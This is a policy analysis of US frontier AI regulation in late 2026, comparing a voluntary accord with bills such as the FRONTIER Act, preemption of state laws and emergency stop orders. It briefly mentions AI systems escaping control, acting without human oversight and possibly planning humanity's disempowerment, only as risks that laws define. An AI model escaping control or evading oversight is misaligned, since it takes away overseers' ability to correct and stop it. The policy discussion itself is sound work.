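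Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but not enough to override a veto by Trump. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle. Trump could change his position, and anyone who cites it as a reason to accept his voluntary accord is treating it as fixed. But companies and campaigners who can't change his mind still have to plan for it.

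The second premise is plausible but hard to test. An external auditor who finds a serious fault might persuade a board to fix it, but PYMNTS notes that companies don't have to publish the results. The accord's external auditors also needn't work inside the companies, so Thayer overstates its terms when he writes that each developer agreed to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI made that pledge separately. Thayer also proposes a second accord, under which developers would devote at least 75% of their computing to customers instead of self-improvement, and he relies on embedded evaluators to check compliance. Without them, the public would largely have to trust the companies' own claims that they were complying.

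Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk that a statute could remove. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow down, four paying customers of AI services filed a proposed class action. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The case may fail, but the threat of such suits gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

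### Do voluntary measures displace legislation?

Critics attack the third premise most, because a voluntary agreement may reassure the public and let opponents of a bill say that the problem is already being addressed.

Economists have explained why companies might want this. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the public's effort. In the model, everyone may gain from avoiding a campaign if the law would have been only slightly stricter. In American data on toxic chemicals, they found that companies cut their emissions faster where conservation groups had more members, and so where stricter regulation was more likely. These data show that the threat of a law encourages voluntary action, but not that voluntary action prevents the law.

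The history of online privacy offers some evidence that self-regulation can delay legislation. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised Congress that a privacy law wasn't appropriate yet, because the industry was making progress on its own. A year later it found that only about 20% of the commercial websites it sampled followed all four of its basic privacy principles even in part, and it asked for legislation. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress passed no general online privacy law in the next two decades. Companies would have lobbied against a law anyway, so self-regulation wasn't the only reason none passed.

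In AI policy, the best evidence that executive action displaces legislation is that the legislation promised after the 2023 commitments never followed. But nobody has shown that Congress would have acted without those commitments. The Next Web suggests the June order could displace legislation by giving the administration a document to point to when people ask about oversight. Trump used the September accord in much the same way. Rugaber and colleagues report that after lunch with the executives, he told reporters they had agreed on self-regulation "and we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI".

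So far the accord hasn't reduced the pressure for a law. In an exit poll five weeks after the accord, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Within ten weeks of it, members of Congress had produced two new bills and a revised one that would let the government block dangerous models. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP in December that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year before because of public interest and pressure from new state laws.

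This is good evidence against the strong version of the displacement claim, that a voluntary agreement quickly ends the demand for legislation. It's weaker evidence against a milder version, because the election and the continuing incidents would have raised demand anyway. Writing a bill is also easy for a legislator. The accord is more likely to matter when a wavering Republican has to vote on whether to defy the president and can argue for giving the companies' auditors time to work. No such vote had taken place by early December.

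Vance has given one of the better reasons not to stop at executive action. In September he said Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulation "so that we actually are able to make it stick". The New Republic reported in *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* that on 1 December he urged Congress to pass free speech protections for the age of AI before a Democrat becomes president. His December remarks concerned censorship, but the same reasoning applies to rules on pathogens and self-improving AI.

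## What would legislation add, and what could it cost?

Vance wants a law because it would be harder for the next president to undo than an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety with one signature, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

Legislation can add wider coverage and larger penalties as well as durability. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. These requirements would apply whether or not the developer had signed a pledge or sold anything to the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties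 of up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

Congress can also guarantee companies the right to go to court, as this bill does for developers that the government orders to stop. Only Congress can provide lasting funding. The discussion draft that preceded the bill would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, slightly more than the $84 million a year IFP recommended. But such figures usually authorise spending without providing it, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

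### Do statutes really last?

A statute can stay in force while officials ignore it. Even after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department in 2025 not to enforce it while he arranged a sale. He could treat an AI statute the same way.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue developers too. However, a state couldn't sue a developer while the federal attorney general was already suing it over the same violation. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

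Congress can also create a duty without giving the responsible agency enough resources to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. It concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, has the same weakness. It would require an NSA review of up to 60 days that covers help with biological weapons, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release its model if the government ran out of time. But without the deadline exception, a shortage of reviewers would keep every new model off the market.

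Legislatures also postpone AI rules they have already passed. The EU delayed its AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and a year later moved its start from February to June 2026.

Still, delaying the European rules required a new law and about eight months of public negotiation, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. By contrast, Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office. A statute makes a rule much harder to drop quickly or quietly, though it doesn't guarantee enforcement.

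### What do the existing AI laws require?

Europe and several American states already have laws on frontier models.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcement | Does it cover internal deployment? | Does it cover biological risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only weakly, because the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market | Yes |
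| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Yes; large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, in the safety framework | Yes |

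Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws. States have apparently also begun to require outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists outside evaluation, risk disclosure and incident reporting among the subjects on which Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state law.

The European law has the strongest enforcement, because the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model. Its preamble mentions the risk of models that train other models. But an American company that used such a model only for its own research, and never offered it in Europe, would mostly escape the law's duties. California can learn more about internal deployment, though SB 53 gives it no power to halt a dangerous model.

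As IFP noted, the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duties in California's and New York's laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points to a likely reason in the state definitions, which generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The June discussion draft dropped that condition, and the FRONTIER Act covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack under that definition.

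### Where do the federal bills stand?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills, and all of them will expire when the current Congress ends in January.

The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. Instead, Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

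The June draft would also have given CAISI permanent legal standing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft borrowed this text from an older bipartisan bill, under which the commerce secretary appoints CAISI's director. That would protect the office better than its director, since nothing in the arrangement would obviously have kept Collin Burns in the job. The FRONTIER Act instead gives most of its powers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

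The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. The outline includes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports the bill partly because it would let her state set its own safeguards.

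The proposals differ on who could order a model stopped. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary do so directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Homeland Security Department and require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Anthropic's draft, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for the order.

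These bills address biological weapons more directly than self-improvement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to cause this harm by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. A company that had doubled the pace of its research would have nothing special to report unless it also foresaw such an incident. Trahan's planned additions on recursive self-improvement would partly fill this gap.

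Amodei would go further. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he would also require a risk assessment before training or internal deployment. The wait would give people time to study each new model, though a company that develops models as quickly as Anthropic might finish another before the wait ends.

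The most drastic proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced matching bills in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and on systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House version would also pause work on any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The ban's definition is also a problem, because lawyers could argue that some models already on sale match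 people across a broad range of tasks.

### What did the November elections change?

From January, Democrats will chair the committees that decide which of these bills get a hearing. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban then. But with 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

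House Democrats may also argue among themselves about who writes the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

The larger change is that more states can now pass strict AI laws, because Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more states. This gives companies a stronger reason to want a federal deal. Democrats are more willing to keep state laws, and they will write the first draft of that deal. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

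### Can the president displace state AI laws?

A valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Agency rules can also preempt state law if a statute authorises them, but a president can't do so merely by signing an order.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore attacked state AI laws indirectly. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed Commerce to withhold funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose laws the department objected to. The task force started work in January, but the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce review had stalled by May, as had related work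 at two other agencies. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says the 2025 ban would have eliminated targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing".

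If Congress did that now, while federal measures remained voluntary, a developer could stop publishing its safety framework and reporting incidents to California. Signing the accord, offering its model for the classified review and working with CAISI would all remain optional. The public would lose the most information about internal deployment, because the state laws are almost the only American rules that require companies to disclose anything about it. A company would also no longer have to tell any government how it decides whether a model is too helpful to someone making a pathogen.

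The FRONTIER Act could open a smaller version of this gap. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption section has no delayed start. For most of that year, a company might have neither a state nor a federal duty to keep a framework. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the new duties begin.

The bill's wording would also cause legal disputes. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it isn't clear whether a law that California passed in 2025 counts as "new", although Trahan's office lists that law among the targets. The bill would exempt "generally applicable" laws, and LawAI expects courts to disagree about which laws qualify.

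### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues for a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. If several states each define a safety incident differently, a developer will spend time comparing definitions that it could have spent on the incident itself. States also can't conduct foreign policy or run the classified tests that matter most for biological weapons. LawAI accepts that the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier AI, because developing it is largely a matter of interstate commerce.

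This is a good argument for a federal rule but a poor one for preempting state laws without one. In two examples from LawAI's history of earlier technologies, Congress decided what it wanted to do before it restricted the states. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services but let them keep their rules on matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. In 1935, after decades of city and state regulation of electricity, it took over regulation of the interstate wholesale trade and left retail sales to the states.

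A federal minimum that lets states go further would avoid the gap entirely, but companies would still face some of the patchwork. A single ceiling would give companies more certainty, but no state could step in with a stronger rule if the federal government failed to enforce its own. Preemption has opponents in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling it a "non-starter".

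### What could a statute cost?

A law written too early can make a mistake hard to correct, because companies and officials organise their work around it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the under secretary could raise the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and only another act of Congress could bring them back under the rule. The drafters presumably wanted to stop officials from extending the law to small companies, but they could have allowed a lower threshold for models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests.

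**Small developers.** Compliance costs weigh more on a company with 50 staff than on one with 5,000. The FRONTIER Act addresses this fairly well, since a start-up that never trains a model above the threshold has no duties under it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the duties above the threshold, which increase with revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer must publish model reports and report critical incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also need a safety framework and an annual audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, they must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

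A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher step. So a laboratory that spent billions on self-improving AI, sold nothing and had no rich parent company would have only the lightest duties. Yet it would be among the hardest for outsiders to watch. Anthropic's draft would cover it, because that bill applies to companies that train very large models and have either high AI revenue or high research spending.

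**Capture by large developers.** OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has written its own bill. They may sincerely want rules, but they can also afford to comply with rules that a new competitor can't. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology that warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from rivals. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, adds that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless officials also have other tools.

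If developers capture the system, they will probably do so through the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier, and the verifier would be immune from most lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. The government would license verifiers, check their independence and revoke the licences of bad ones, a considerable improvement on the White House accord. But a verifier with only a handful of possible customers would still have a reason to keep them happy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also wants compulsory DNA screening, argues that government should do the checking at first because no independent private market exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly thinks a government team could be faster and more independent, given that there are roughly five frontier laboratories to assess.

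**Lost ground to China.** Critics warn that if Congress slows American companies, Chinese ones will catch up. The risk depends on what the law requires. An incident report takes some staff time, while a 90-day wait before each new model can help with research might lose a noticeable part of the American lead. A pause until a new department is fully staffed could erase the lead. Amodei shares the critics' fear and rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He accepts some slowing, though, and says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The objection also applies to executive action, since the Fable 5 shutdown would have done the same harm if Congress had ordered it.

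### Emergency orders that expire

Several proposals try to limit these drawbacks by imposing light duties now and giving officials stronger powers that they can use only in an emergency. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed version.

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He can then restrict its development, release or internal use.
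2. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Within the first ten, the company can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it only on a new finding.
5. Every order must state what would end it, and Congress receives a copy within three days.

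This would give the executive a clear power to halt a training run, which the older statutes do not. It would also take some power away by making Section 8 the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, but he might have cited foreign spying instead, and a court would then have had to decide what his real reason was.

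The protection for companies is weaker than it looks. Courts could not ordinarily review a provisional order, so a company might lose a model for six weeks before any judge examined the evidence. The Fable 5 restriction lasted less than half that time. The bill also requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Anthropic's version, which involves a judge from the start, would prevent a wrongful shutdown more reliably. It might be slower, but judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the government could act first if a threat outpaced existing standards, subject to prompt review by a court.

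Congress would have little say in how long an order lasted, because the secretary could keep renewing it. A stricter design would let an order lapse unless legislators voted to continue it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does this for emergency regulations, which expire seven days after ministers present them unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Such a rule would be a good safeguard against a president who wanted to keep a rival's model offline, but if Congress were deadlocked, an order could lapse while the danger was real. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the first order run for several weeks and guaranteeing a vote before it expired. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together last up to 135 days without any vote, longer than many training runs.

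### Rules that wait for a trigger

Congress could also pass a rule now that takes effect only after a specified event. This delays the rule for those who think it premature, while giving those who worry about acting too late a commitment that doesn't depend on a future Congress acting.

LawAI (2026) describes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In one example, a limit on exporting dangerous models would start a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify those models. The tool's false positive and false negative rates could each be at most 1%, and it could cost no more than $10,000 per model. The idea is clever because AI good enough to make compliance cheap is probably also good enough to make the rule necessary.

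Even with a 1% error rate, if one model in a hundred were dangerous, about half the models the tool flagged would be harmless, so people would still have to check its results. LawAI also admits that a secretary who disliked the rule could delay the finding. Congress could set a deadline for the finding or let a court decide whether the condition had been met.

The trigger also suits some dangers better than others. A screening tool for pathogen-related abilities might become cheap and accurate long before or long after AI could automate its own research, so the rule would start at the wrong time for one of the two risks. For self-improvement, legislators could use a trigger more closely tied to the danger, such as the share of research tasks that a company's models carry out without close supervision. But the company would supply the figures, so a reporting duty and a way to check the reports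 would have to come first.

### "Radical optionality"

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI build a whole strategy around putting information and capacity first. Their essay *Radical Optionality* starts from four assumptions:

1. AI may bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
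3. A technology that matters this much to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for it, so they can't wait until the systems arrive.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need. Bullock (2026) presents these as tools for responding to developments that nobody can foresee. In practice, this means policies that add a good deal of safety and do little to hinder innovation. Mackenzie Arnold, a colleague at the institute, named several at an event on AI containment failures in August: compulsory incident reports, power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into internal deployment and a government ready to respond.

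The strategy fits the two most serious risks quite well. A government that already receives reports on internal deployment could notice AI research accelerating without having to decide in advance how fast is too fast. The staff who read those reports could also watch for the first signs that models were giving novices real help in the laboratory. If the dangers turn out to be smaller than expected, the strategy will also have cost less than a licensing system.

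Critics could reply that the approach only postpones the hard decision. If AI research accelerates as quickly as METR's estimates suggest it might, a government could have excellent information and still need months to agree on a limit. A legal power reserved for emergencies is also available to whoever is president at the time, and he could claim an emergency that doesn't exist. Reports and trained staff are much harder to abuse than a power to stop models, so Congress could provide for those first and attach strict limits to the stopping power from the start. Adding the limits later would be harder because a president who wanted to keep his discretion could veto them.
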